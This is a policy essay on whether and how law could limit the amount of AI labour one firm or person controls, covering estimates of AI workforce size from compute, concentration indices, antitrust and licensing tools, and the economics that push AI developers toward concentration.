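# Limiting how much AI labour one firm or person can control: antitrust, licensing and structural regulation

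## AI workforces and the worry about who controls them

Companies have begun to give AI systems work they used to give to people. *Economic impact of AI*, a running summary by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2026 survey in which one in five American workers said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. A company can run as many copies of such a system as its chips allow. A single firm, or the person who runs it, could therefore come to direct more labour than any employer in history.

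Several kinds of law are relevant to whether a country should let one firm or person control a large AI workforce. The best known is antitrust law (usually called competition law outside the United States), which prohibits monopolising markets, restraining trade and merging in ways that harm competition. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws to address other problems, and few current proposals mention AI labour by name. Most would apply to computer chips, AI models or companies, and would change who directs the AI workers only indirectly, if at all.

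### What an AI worker is

An AI worker is a unit of measure equal to the amount of AI activity that does the work of one full-time person, on tasks that AI can perform. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses "digital worker" in the same sense. Epoch estimates how much text a company's models process in a day, then divides that by the amount that would match one person's working day.

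This definition's restriction to tasks that AI can perform is important. A company with a million AI workers could not dismiss a million people, because most jobs include things the AI does badly or not at all. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models, including the two that lead its own capability index, on real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. So for now AI workers work alongside humans, who set the tasks and check the results.

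An AI workforce is all the AI workers that one firm or person can direct at a given time. AI labour is the work they do, whether it replaces human work or adds to it.

### Why copies depend on compute

Developers put most of their effort into a model before it does any useful work. In training, they run a huge quantity of data through thousands of chips to set the model's internal numbers. The result is a file. Anyone who has it can run the model on other chips, and running a trained model to do work is called inference. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives typical figures of tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model and a few dozen to run one instance of it. With 30,000 chips for training and 30 per instance, the training cluster could run a thousand instances at once as soon as training ended.

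Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives a much larger figure in a passage that opens *Counting AGIs*. He writes that the resources used to train a model could run "millions of instances" of it, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. Part of the gap presumably comes from how each source counts instances, since one set of chips can serve many users at once.

The arithmetic behind an AI workforce is short. Let *I* be the compute (the capacity of AI chips) that a firm has for inference, and *c* the compute that one AI worker uses. The number of AI workers is then

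*N* = *I* / *c*

Doubling *I* doubles *N*. Epoch's model of AI output is based on the same assumption, that doubling the inference compute for a given trained model doubles both the number of copies and the output. If a developer gets better results by letting a model compute for longer on each task, *c* rises and *N* falls, as GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out about newer models. If a model needs a hundred times the compute per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many workers. Better hardware has the opposite effect. By Epoch's November 2026 estimate, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

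The formula does not include hiring. An ordinary firm that wants to double its staff has to find, persuade and train new people. A country can double its stock of chips in a year, which it cannot do with its population, and each new copy of a model is as skilled as the last. Growth is still limited by the factories, buildings and electricity that chips need, but a firm can buy those more directly than it can hire a hundred thousand experienced engineers.

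### Four roles that one company may or may not combine

The question of who owns AI workers has no single answer. If an insurer uses them to handle claims, for example, a cloud company might own the chips and an AI developer the model, while the insurer rents the service. Somebody at the insurer, perhaps the head of claims, decides which claims the AI workers read, what they may pay out, and when they must pass a case to a person.

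OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models), still rented most of the chips they used in autumn 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google comes closest to filling every role, since it owns chips, trains its own models, sells access to them and uses them in its own business. But it does not direct everything that runs on its hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that Google's own laboratory cannot use the capacity Anthropic rents from Google.

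Control here means the power to decide what AI workers do, which may be separate from owning the chips or receiving the profit. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) expects the leading AI companies to "control a large part of the world's cognitive labor force", because a model can serve customers anywhere. But a company that rents AI workers to a million customers mostly supplies them, and the customers set the tasks. Supplying the workers does give the company some power to withhold or shape their work, though not to choose it. Carvalho imagines AI companies cutting off a country or a disfavoured firm, much as a union calls a strike, and a developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests.

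A developer has the most complete control over AI workers when it uses them only internally. No customer gives them instructions or sees what they produce.

Suppose a company, the example firm, directs 60 million of a country's 100 million AI workers. If it rented 50 million of them to customers who decided what the workers did, it would still supply 60 per cent of the country's AI workers but would direct only 10 million. A limit on how many AI workers a company may supply would treat the two cases alike, while a limit on how many it may direct would not.

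### The worry in its plainest form

Until now, very large projects have needed many people. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Each of those people could refuse an order, leave, go on strike or tell a newspaper, so a leader had to keep most of them convinced that the work was good, or at least tolerable. A leader with a large enough AI workforce might not need to convince anyone.

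This argument is strongest when AI workers function properly and do exactly what they are told, because then the character of the person giving the orders matters more than anything else. Carvalho asks who controls the people who control the AI.

The Manhattan Project's large workforce may not have been much of a brake on it. Most of the workers did not know that they were building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left on grounds of conscience, and another physicist, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design to the Soviet Union, but the project still finished. One person's refusal rarely stops a project. If the need for workers restrains a leader, it is because the leader expects that many would refuse together or that replacing them would cost too much.

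This also suggests the brake could weaken well before AI can do every job. A leader who needs five hundred people can select them for loyalty far more easily than one who needs fifty thousand. The 80,000 Hours profile makes a similar argument about AI companies and governments, where AI may replace more and more staff until very few people hold a great deal of power. But firms still depend on human employees for much of what they do, as Epoch's office test indicates, and the profile does not present the outcome as settled. More companies might reach the frontier, or competition might give everyone equally good AI.

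Some of the companies concerned accept part of this worry. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, AI could "deepen and compound incumbents' advantages". This warning is about commercial advantage, and the claim that a large AI workforce leads to political power needs a separate argument.

### Three kinds of concentration

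Antitrust law addresses the most familiar kind of concentration, in which a few firms sell most of the product in one market and their customers have nowhere else to go. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns of a monopoly or oligopoly in the agents that consumers now use to book restaurants or compare insurance plans. The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, quoted by Bologa (2026) in *AI Antitrust*, describe a "double harm" when sellers of AI have market power, in which displaced workers earn less and AI costs more. Under competition, people who lost work to AI would at least gain something as buyers when prices fell, but market power takes away some of that gain.

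A firm can also become very large across a whole economy without dominating any one market. Suppose that AI workers do a quarter of the work in every industry and that the example firm directs 60 per cent of them in each. The firm then does 15 per cent of the work in every industry, and so 15 per cent of all the work in the country. No court would call that a monopoly of insurance, law or accountancy, yet today, according to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Carvalho thinks concentration on this scale is possible because AI is an input to almost every kind of thinking work. The paper presents it as a tail risk, and it depends on advanced AI remaining expensive to build and hard to imitate.

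The last kind occurs inside a firm, when one person gains control of its whole workforce. Large companies have always diluted the power of their heads. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, cannot supervise 200,000 employees, so he relies on some 30,000 middle managers to filter the information that reaches him and interpret his instructions. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines copies of a single "AI Sundar" in all of those posts, so that every product plan and negotiation follows from one vision. Shareholders would find it harder to object, because the head of the firm would know nearly everything about it while they would know no more than they do now. Dwarkesh gives the essay only a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right. It seems more certain that automation would concentrate power to some degree, since each layer of managers a firm replaces removes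 people who might have argued.

A remedy that increases competition may still leave a few people in control of many AI workers. If a court split the example firm into two companies of 30 million AI workers each, customers would have another supplier to choose from, but one person might still direct each company's workers.

### The legal tools, before and after harm

Governments have roughly six kinds of tool. Antitrust enforcement after the fact lets an authority or an injured rival take a firm to court for monopolising a market, and the court may order the firm to change its conduct or sell part of its business. Merger review lets an authority examine a purchase and try to stop it; the US Department of Justice is now inquiring into chip designer Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Bologa describes. Rules set in advance forbid or require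 certain conduct even if no one has proved harm, for example by barring a firm from owning businesses in two lines of trade or making it serve rivals on the same terms as itself. Licensing makes an activity unlawful without official permission. A cap is a fixed legal limit on how much of something, such as chips or AI workers, one owner may hold or use. Under public ownership, the state or another public body owns chips, models or whole companies.

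These tools differ mainly in when they apply. American antitrust law mostly applies after the conduct has occurred and requires evidence. *Antitrust Undone* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours this approach, says that since a 1977 Supreme Court decision, federal judges have rejected suits that could not show harm to competition, except in cases of explicit collusion. The European Union's Digital Markets Act instead bans listed practices outright for the largest digital platforms. ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to Digital Antitrust Regulation* (2025) recounts that the EU adopted the act after more than 15 years of case-by-case action against large American technology firms.

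Rules set in advance will sometimes forbid conduct that would have hurt nobody, while enforcement after the fact can come too late. Baer and Wheeler make the second complaint about technology markets in *Too little, too late*, and Google is a recent example. Two federal judges found that the company had illegally monopolised markets, one in search and one in advertising technology, but neither broke it up (Hendrix 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). The search case took almost four years from complaint to verdict, long enough for an AI workforce that only doubled each year to grow about sixteenfold.

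No country appears to limit by law how many AI workers one owner may direct. It is easier to be confident of this for the United States, where the press follows each new AI bill, than for every legislature in the world. The American bills of recent months aim at other things:

- A September House bill would set security standards for AI agents, as Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reports.
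- Another, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced AI system. That is a licence, though one concerned with what a system can do. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it long odds in Congress.
- An October bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if joblessness jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

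Casar's other bill, introduced in August, comes closest to addressing the quantity of AI labour. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), it would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell (the fragments of text that models process) or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. The tax would make AI labour more expensive without limiting how much of it one owner could direct. Because the tax as described applies to sales, a developer that kept another million AI workers for internal use would owe nothing extra for them.

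## How large an AI workforce is and who has the compute to run one

A country would have to count AI workers before it could limit how many one owner may direct. No developer appears to publish a count. Outside researchers have made several estimates, but these differ widely, and the researchers know more about the compute used to run the workers than about the workers.

### Counting OpenAI's AI workers

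In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many AI workers OpenAI had the hardware to run. It used the method described earlier, dividing a day's tokens by the tokens in one person's working day.

Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways, first from its chips and then from its usage. OpenAI had access to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (a unit of compute equal to one Nvidia H100 chip), and about 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, were running models for users. Those chips could do roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Customers who reach the model through their own software might add a quarter, bringing the total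 to 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

For the human side, Epoch used the speed of thought, because people think far more words than they speak or write. At 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens. The division is then

19 trillion / 240,000 ≈ 80 million AI workers

This result depends on a GPT-5 token being worth the same as a token of human thought, which may be wrong. Epoch therefore tried a second conversion, using software tasks that the research group METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so it would need 0.8 to 8 million tokens to match an eight-hour working day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by those figures gives between 2.4 million and 24 million AI workers.

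Epoch combined the two conversions into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. But the top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom, so it would be hard to base a law on this estimate.

The interval is so wide because it comes from multiplying several uncertain quantities. Epoch did not know how large GPT-5 was, and its guess for the part of the model used for each token covers a sixfold range. It assumed that OpenAI's chips ran at 5 to 30 per cent of their peak speed, another sixfold range. Estimates of the number of tokens in a human working day run from 240,000 to 8 million, a range of more than thirtyfold.

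OpenAI could settle the first two by disclosing its records, but not the last, because the right conversion from tokens to human labour depends on the task. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person would get through by thinking at normal speed, and it may use many more than that to repair a program. Two companies that process the same number of tokens could therefore have AI workforces of very different sizes.

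Some researchers instead divide compute by the processing power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would match about 100,000 brains. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its median of 7 million is only 70 times larger. Even a seventyfold gap is the difference between the workforce of a big company and that of a small country.

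### Estimates for the whole world

*Compute as People*, a post by the blogger caseymilkweed, estimates how much labour all the world's AI chips could supply. It compares what AI models and human engineers cost on the same tasks, and concludes that an H100 can do about one hour of expert work in half an hour, where the model can do the work at all. At that rate, the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, equal to about 1 per cent of the world's knowledge workers.

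01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a personal estimate from early 2026, is based on a worker that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. That is 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, well inside the range Epoch took from METR's tasks. It estimates 6.8 million such workers worldwide from the number of chips, about 8 million from the revenue of AI companies, and 15.4 million from available electricity. The chip-based figure is slightly below Epoch's median for OpenAI alone several months earlier, although OpenAI uses only a fraction of the world's chips. Neither source made an obvious mistake, but the methods are rough enough to produce a gap this large.

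The newest estimate, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), is a projection based on the memory that chipmakers expect to ship from 2025 through 2027, since memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Li and Bye calculated how many chips this memory would allow and how many agents each chip could run. According to Epoch AI, these chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at the same time using the most capable models. An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so Li and Bye multiplied by 4.2 to get the equivalent of 140 to 700 million full-time workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could supply the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

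These figures are hours of running time, a weaker measure than the AI worker defined earlier, because in an hour an agent might finish a week of somebody's work or produce nothing usable. They also hold only if every chip runs agents. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye more cautiously assume that 20 per cent of the compute serves paying customers. That share would reduce the count for top models to between 28 and 140 million. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even the reduced range reaches the size of a large national workforce.

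### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025. The shares in the last two columns follow from its medians, and those in the final column also rely on an assumed world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of the world |
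|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

These figures include compute for research and training as well as for running AI workers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two purposes in 2025. Half of 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 870,000, which would run nearly 13 million AI workers instead of 7 million at the rate Epoch used in October 2025. A developer could change this split by pausing its research and using many of those chips to run AI workers, so total compute gives some indication of the workforce a company could field at short notice.

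The table also leaves out some AI workers that run on OpenAI's models. Microsoft offers those models through its own cloud service, and OpenAI receives some of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips they run on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting this compute might raise OpenAI's total by around 25 per cent, and by 50 per cent at most.

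The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, based on the September medians. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. Epoch's figure of 16 million in operation assumes that installation takes one quarter, and a delay of two quarters would lower it to 12 million. Epoch concluded in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The September medians agree with this if the total is 16 million, since the five's share is then 38 per cent, but if the total is 12 million their share is slightly over half.

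Much of the remaining compute does work that few people would call labour. Google and Meta use large numbers of chips to choose which advertisements and videos people see. Other chips go to smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, and researchers who work on images, biology or robots.

### The concentration index depends on the market

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares:

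HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains that under the 2023 American merger guidelines, authorities presume that a merger may be harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500.

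If the market consists of the five developers in the table, the index for compute is

809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 ≈ 2,220

That is well above 1,800. If the market is all the AI compute in operation worldwide, each share is smaller and the five together contribute only about 325. The other users add to this, though probably not enough to bring the total above 1,800. If ten users split the remaining 62 per cent equally, for example, they would add about 380, for a total near 705.

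Better data on the chips would do little to close this gap. Setting the estimate for Google DeepMind at the top of its 90 per cent interval, with the others at their medians, moves the five-developer index only to about 2,450, and setting it at the bottom leaves the index almost unchanged. The choice of market changes the index much more, and that choice depends on what customers would accept as a substitute. A bank that needs the most capable model to write its software might have five suppliers or fewer, but it can choose among dozens if a cheaper model can sort its post. The five-developer market also leaves out every Chinese developer, which matters if customers are willing to use Chinese models.

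The index also depends on what is counted. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) uses shares of the market for running language models and finds that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,290 in early 2025. The paper calls the later figure moderately concentrated, which is correct under the 2010 guidelines but not the 2023 ones. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gets much lower values, 540 for compute and hardware and 360 for models, because it counts business relationships and weights all contracts equally, whatever their size. It acknowledges that using revenue shares would probably give higher values.

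*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose among many models. It found that the market "instead consolidates" when measured in dollars rather than tokens, with concentration among model makers rising 72 per cent, which an authority that counted only tokens would miss.

An index of compute can also change without a merger. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the lease had been in force at the end of 2025, it would have raised the five-developer index by about 140 points but left an index of chip ownership unchanged.

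### How quickly a small share could grow

The low worldwide figure might not last. In May 2026 Epoch AI considered what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the world total, for example by quadrupling each year while the total tripled. After *t* years their combined share would be

20% × (4/3)^*t*

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
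|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined share | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

Epoch rounds the last figure to about 80 per cent. If the two companies were equal in size, their contribution to the worldwide index would rise from 200 to about 3,550 over those five years. An authority that checked in the second year would still find only about 630, plus whatever other users added.

Epoch calls this a naïve illustration, and the later years are the least plausible. While the two companies are small, they can grow by taking chips that others would have used, but once they use most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. Quadrupling each year would then require the industry to more than double its annual investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

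The early part of the illustration looks reasonable so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Because a dollar buys more compute each year, both companies are probably still gaining share of the world's AI compute, Anthropic faster than OpenAI.

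### What a law could count

Any law that limits the size of AI workforces has to specify a unit of measurement. Chips are an obvious candidate, because they are physical objects and the largest collections are in buildings that are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses H100-equivalents to compare different chips. Epoch divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so one of Google's newer TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.

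However, a chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how many AI workers it can run. To write each new token, a chip has to read both the model and the conversation so far from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how much Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the newest in wide use at the end of 2025, could produce with one large open model. If each request came with 8,000 tokens to read, all the Blackwell chips in the world could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens to read, as in some long agent tasks, the same chips could write only 500 million.

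For this reason, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents mentioned earlier comes from that index. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so the average H100-equivalent could run about 1.8 times as many agents after a year. A legal limit set in H100-equivalents would have loosened by the same factor without a change in the law.

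Limiting power has some of the same advantages as limiting chips, since an inspector can read an electricity meter and OpenAI already discloses its computing capacity in gigawatts. But new chips do far more with each watt. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. On one model, Nvidia reports 61,400 for its GB300 system and 2,600 for its older H200. On those figures, an owner held to a fixed amount of power could run almost 24 times as many agents by replacing the old chips with new ones. Nvidia has an interest in making its new product look good, and the ratio would differ for other models, but even a fraction of that gain would undermine a fixed limit on power.

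Counting tokens comes closer to measuring the work itself, and developers already do it for billing. Google recently reported a total of 1.2 billion tokens a second. Epoch thinks this probably includes text that the models read as well as text they write. If they read eight tokens for every one they write, they write only about 130 million a second, so lawmakers would have to specify which tokens a limit covers. They would also have to decide whether a token from a small model that summarises search results counts as much as one from a model that designs software. A developer could avoid a limit on tokens by training models that finish a job in fewer of them, and falling costs push developers to do that anyway.

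Counting completed tasks would best fit the definition of an AI worker. It would require a list of everything the AI completed and an estimate of how long a person would have taken to do each task. METR has made such estimates for test problems in software, but no one has them for the ordinary work of an insurer or a law firm. Research on prices has also lacked data. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) could not establish that completed tasks had become cheaper after adjusting for quality. The data covered only 14 of 87 models that had offered the lowest cost for a given level of performance. An authority would depend on the developer's own count of AI workers in internal use.

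Spending is the easiest unit to audit but perhaps the quickest to go out of date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests fell about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. If the cost of real work fell at the same rate, a firm with a fixed budget could buy thirteen times as much work each year as the year before.

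Zhu found a much slower decline. List prices per token, adjusted for model capability, fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all in the last seven months. At the 40 per cent rate, a fixed budget would buy about 1.7 times as much each year as the year before. The two results differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each level of performance, while Zhu averages over the whole range of models on sale, including many that are poor value.

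A legislature might try to lower a spending limit each year to keep up with falling AI prices, but the usual price statistics would be little help because they follow the same product from month to month. Zhu found that AI prices measured this way fell by only about 7 per cent a year, because most of the gain comes with new models and the old ones keep their prices.

A limit could instead be a share of the country's total, such as 30 per cent of all AI compute. This limit would not loosen if the compute needed per AI worker fell equally for every firm. But the authority would have to measure every large user instead of one, and a firm's share of compute can differ from its share of AI workers. Suppose a firm uses 40 per cent of a country's inference compute and its models need half as much compute per worker as its rivals' models. By the formula *N* = *I* / *c*, it runs 57 per cent of the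 AI workers. The limit would therefore let the firm with the best technology run the most AI workers, and that firm is also the most likely to grow large.

### The example firm in full

Suppose an authority has solved these problems and can count AI workers exactly. It finds 100 million of them in the example firm's country, controlled by four companies.

| Company | AI workers | Share | Share squared |
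|---|---|---|---|
| Example firm | 60 million | 60% | 3,600 |
| First rival | 20 million | 20% | 400 |
| Second rival | 10 million | 10% | 100 |
| Third rival | 10 million | 10% | 100 |

The index for AI labour is therefore 4,200, more than twice the level at which American authorities begin to presume that a merger may be harmful. A merger between two firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, so if the example firm bought one of its smallest rivals, the index would rise by 1,200, to 5,400. Splitting the example firm into two equal companies would lower the index from 4,200 to 2,400, which is still high.

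The example firm rents out 45 million of its 60 million AI workers. Customers choose what those workers do from day to day, but the firm can still direct them in the sense that it decides what its model will refuse and can take the workers back for its own use as contracts run out. It uses the other 15 million to run businesses in 30 product markets, from insurance to engineering, with an average of half a million AI workers in each. Its share of each market is at most 15 per cent, so it adds at most 225 points to the index for any one of them. An authority that examined the markets one at a time would see a medium-sized competitor in each.

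The index for AI labour also changes if the authority counts workers by who sets their tasks today. Suppose the 45 million rented workers take orders from thousands of small customers and the three rivals keep all their workers for internal use. The example firm then directs 15 per cent of the AI workers, fewer than its largest rival, and the index drops to about 825. This lower figure reflects what the firm controls while the contracts last, whereas the higher one includes the workers it could direct if it stopped renting them out.

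The founder of the example firm holds most of the shareholder votes, and so can choose the board and replace any executive who objects to an order. The index would still be 4,200 if a million small shareholders owned the firm and no single one of them could give an order.

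## What gathers AI labour under one owner and what spreads it

No company appears to hold close to the example firm's 60 per cent share of AI labour. Whether one could reach that share depends partly on what it costs to make and run AI models, and partly on what stops companies from growing, which is an older question in economics.

### Why a large developer has lower costs

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of an AI model into three parts. The developer pays a large sum once to train a general model, a smaller sum to adapt it to each kind of use, and then a little every time the model runs. Leaving adaptation aside, the average cost of a unit of output is

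average cost = *F* / *Q* + *m*

where *F* is the fixed cost of training, *Q* is the amount of output, and *m* is the cost of running the model for one more unit. As *Q* grows, each unit carries less of the training bill and the average cost falls towards *m*.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and lasts a year before a better one replaces it, and running one AI worker for that year costs $5,000.

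| AI workers | Training cost per worker | Average cost per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 10 million | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| 60 million | $167 | $5,167 |

A developer with a million workers cannot compete on price. But the example firm, with 60 million, is only 14 per cent cheaper than a rival with 10 million, and the rival could make that up with a slightly better model. If training cost $100 billion instead, the same two firms would have average costs of $6,667 and $15,000. So fixed costs will drive out all but one firm only if training stays expensive compared with the cost of running all the AI workers that customers want.

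Training costs have risen. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and spending on frontier training that grows about threefold a year. They infer that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast. The market is growing too, and they do not know whether it will grow faster than training costs. Suppose customers pay developers $100 billion a year above the cost of running the models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year. The market then has room for five developers. If the surplus doubles while the cost of staying at the frontier triples, it has room for only three.

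So far the market has become more crowded. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and the top-ranked model had only a 58 per cent chance of beating the fourth-ranked one when users compared their answers. But this competition may not last. Digital platform markets also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses, until most companies gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

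### One model for many trades

A single model can edit a manuscript, plan a holiday, find errors in a program and give health advice. Economists call the savings from using one model for many tasks economies of scope. Korinek and Vipra expect these savings to be very large, because a developer that has trained a model for one trade can enter another for little more than the cost of adapting it.

If general models beat specialised ones in most trades, the supply of AI workers would be concentrated among a few developers. Control over those workers would be less concentrated, because customers often own the data used to adapt a model. A hospital that adapts a rented model to its own treatment records still decides what the AI workers do. To replace the hospital, a developer would need its own patients and records.

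Developers may also learn from their users, because use produces data that can improve the model. This effect is weaker than in a social network, where each new member directly makes the service more useful to the others. Korinek and Vipra do not think user data is the main source of better quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough.

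AI workers might differ from chatbots here. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes an "automation feedback loop", in which agents produce training data as they work and the firm uses it to make them better at the job. The firm can copy each improvement to all its other agents, and Hadfield and Koh expect agents to keep learning from more data than a person could benefit from. If they are right, the firm that directs the most AI workers would also improve them fastest. It might learn the most from workers it uses internally, since it could keep a full record of what they did. Hadfield and Koh present the loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

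### Revenue, research and models kept back

Anthropic's filing for a share sale gives some idea of how far revenue already pays for compute. In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The net loss of $80.7 billion reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, is a poor measure of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to notes that the company had to revalue as its own price rose, and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

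A developer that earns more from each chip than it pays in rent can use the profit to rent more. But this gathers AI labour under one owner only if the leader earns more per chip than its rivals and investors stop funding those rivals. Investors currently fund several. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Elon Musk's xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. If investors became unwilling to fund developers, only those with large revenues could keep buying compute, and the market might concentrate quickly.

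The same loop can ruin a leading firm. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, almost 25 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, also worries about the commitments and attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to an otherwise thriving business.

Automated AI research is probably the most important of these forces if it works, and the hardest to judge. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a developer with better internal models than its competitors will build the next model sooner, and so may pull further ahead each time, provided that progress does not become harder too quickly. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making this loop Anthropic's core business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. This suggests that at least one leading developer expects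 automated research to decide who wins, though the existence of a plan is not evidence that it will work.

Automated research could also make a given delay matter more. If the output of an AI worker doubles every year, a rival six months behind has workers about 70 per cent as productive as the leader's. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same six-month delay would leave the rival's workers one sixty-fourth as productive.

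One developer may not get all of this benefit, for two reasons. Rivals can also use AI in their research, so the leader's advantage depends on how much better its internal models are than the ones rivals own or can rent. Research also needs compute for experiments, so a developer with faster researchers but no more chips may soon have to wait for results.

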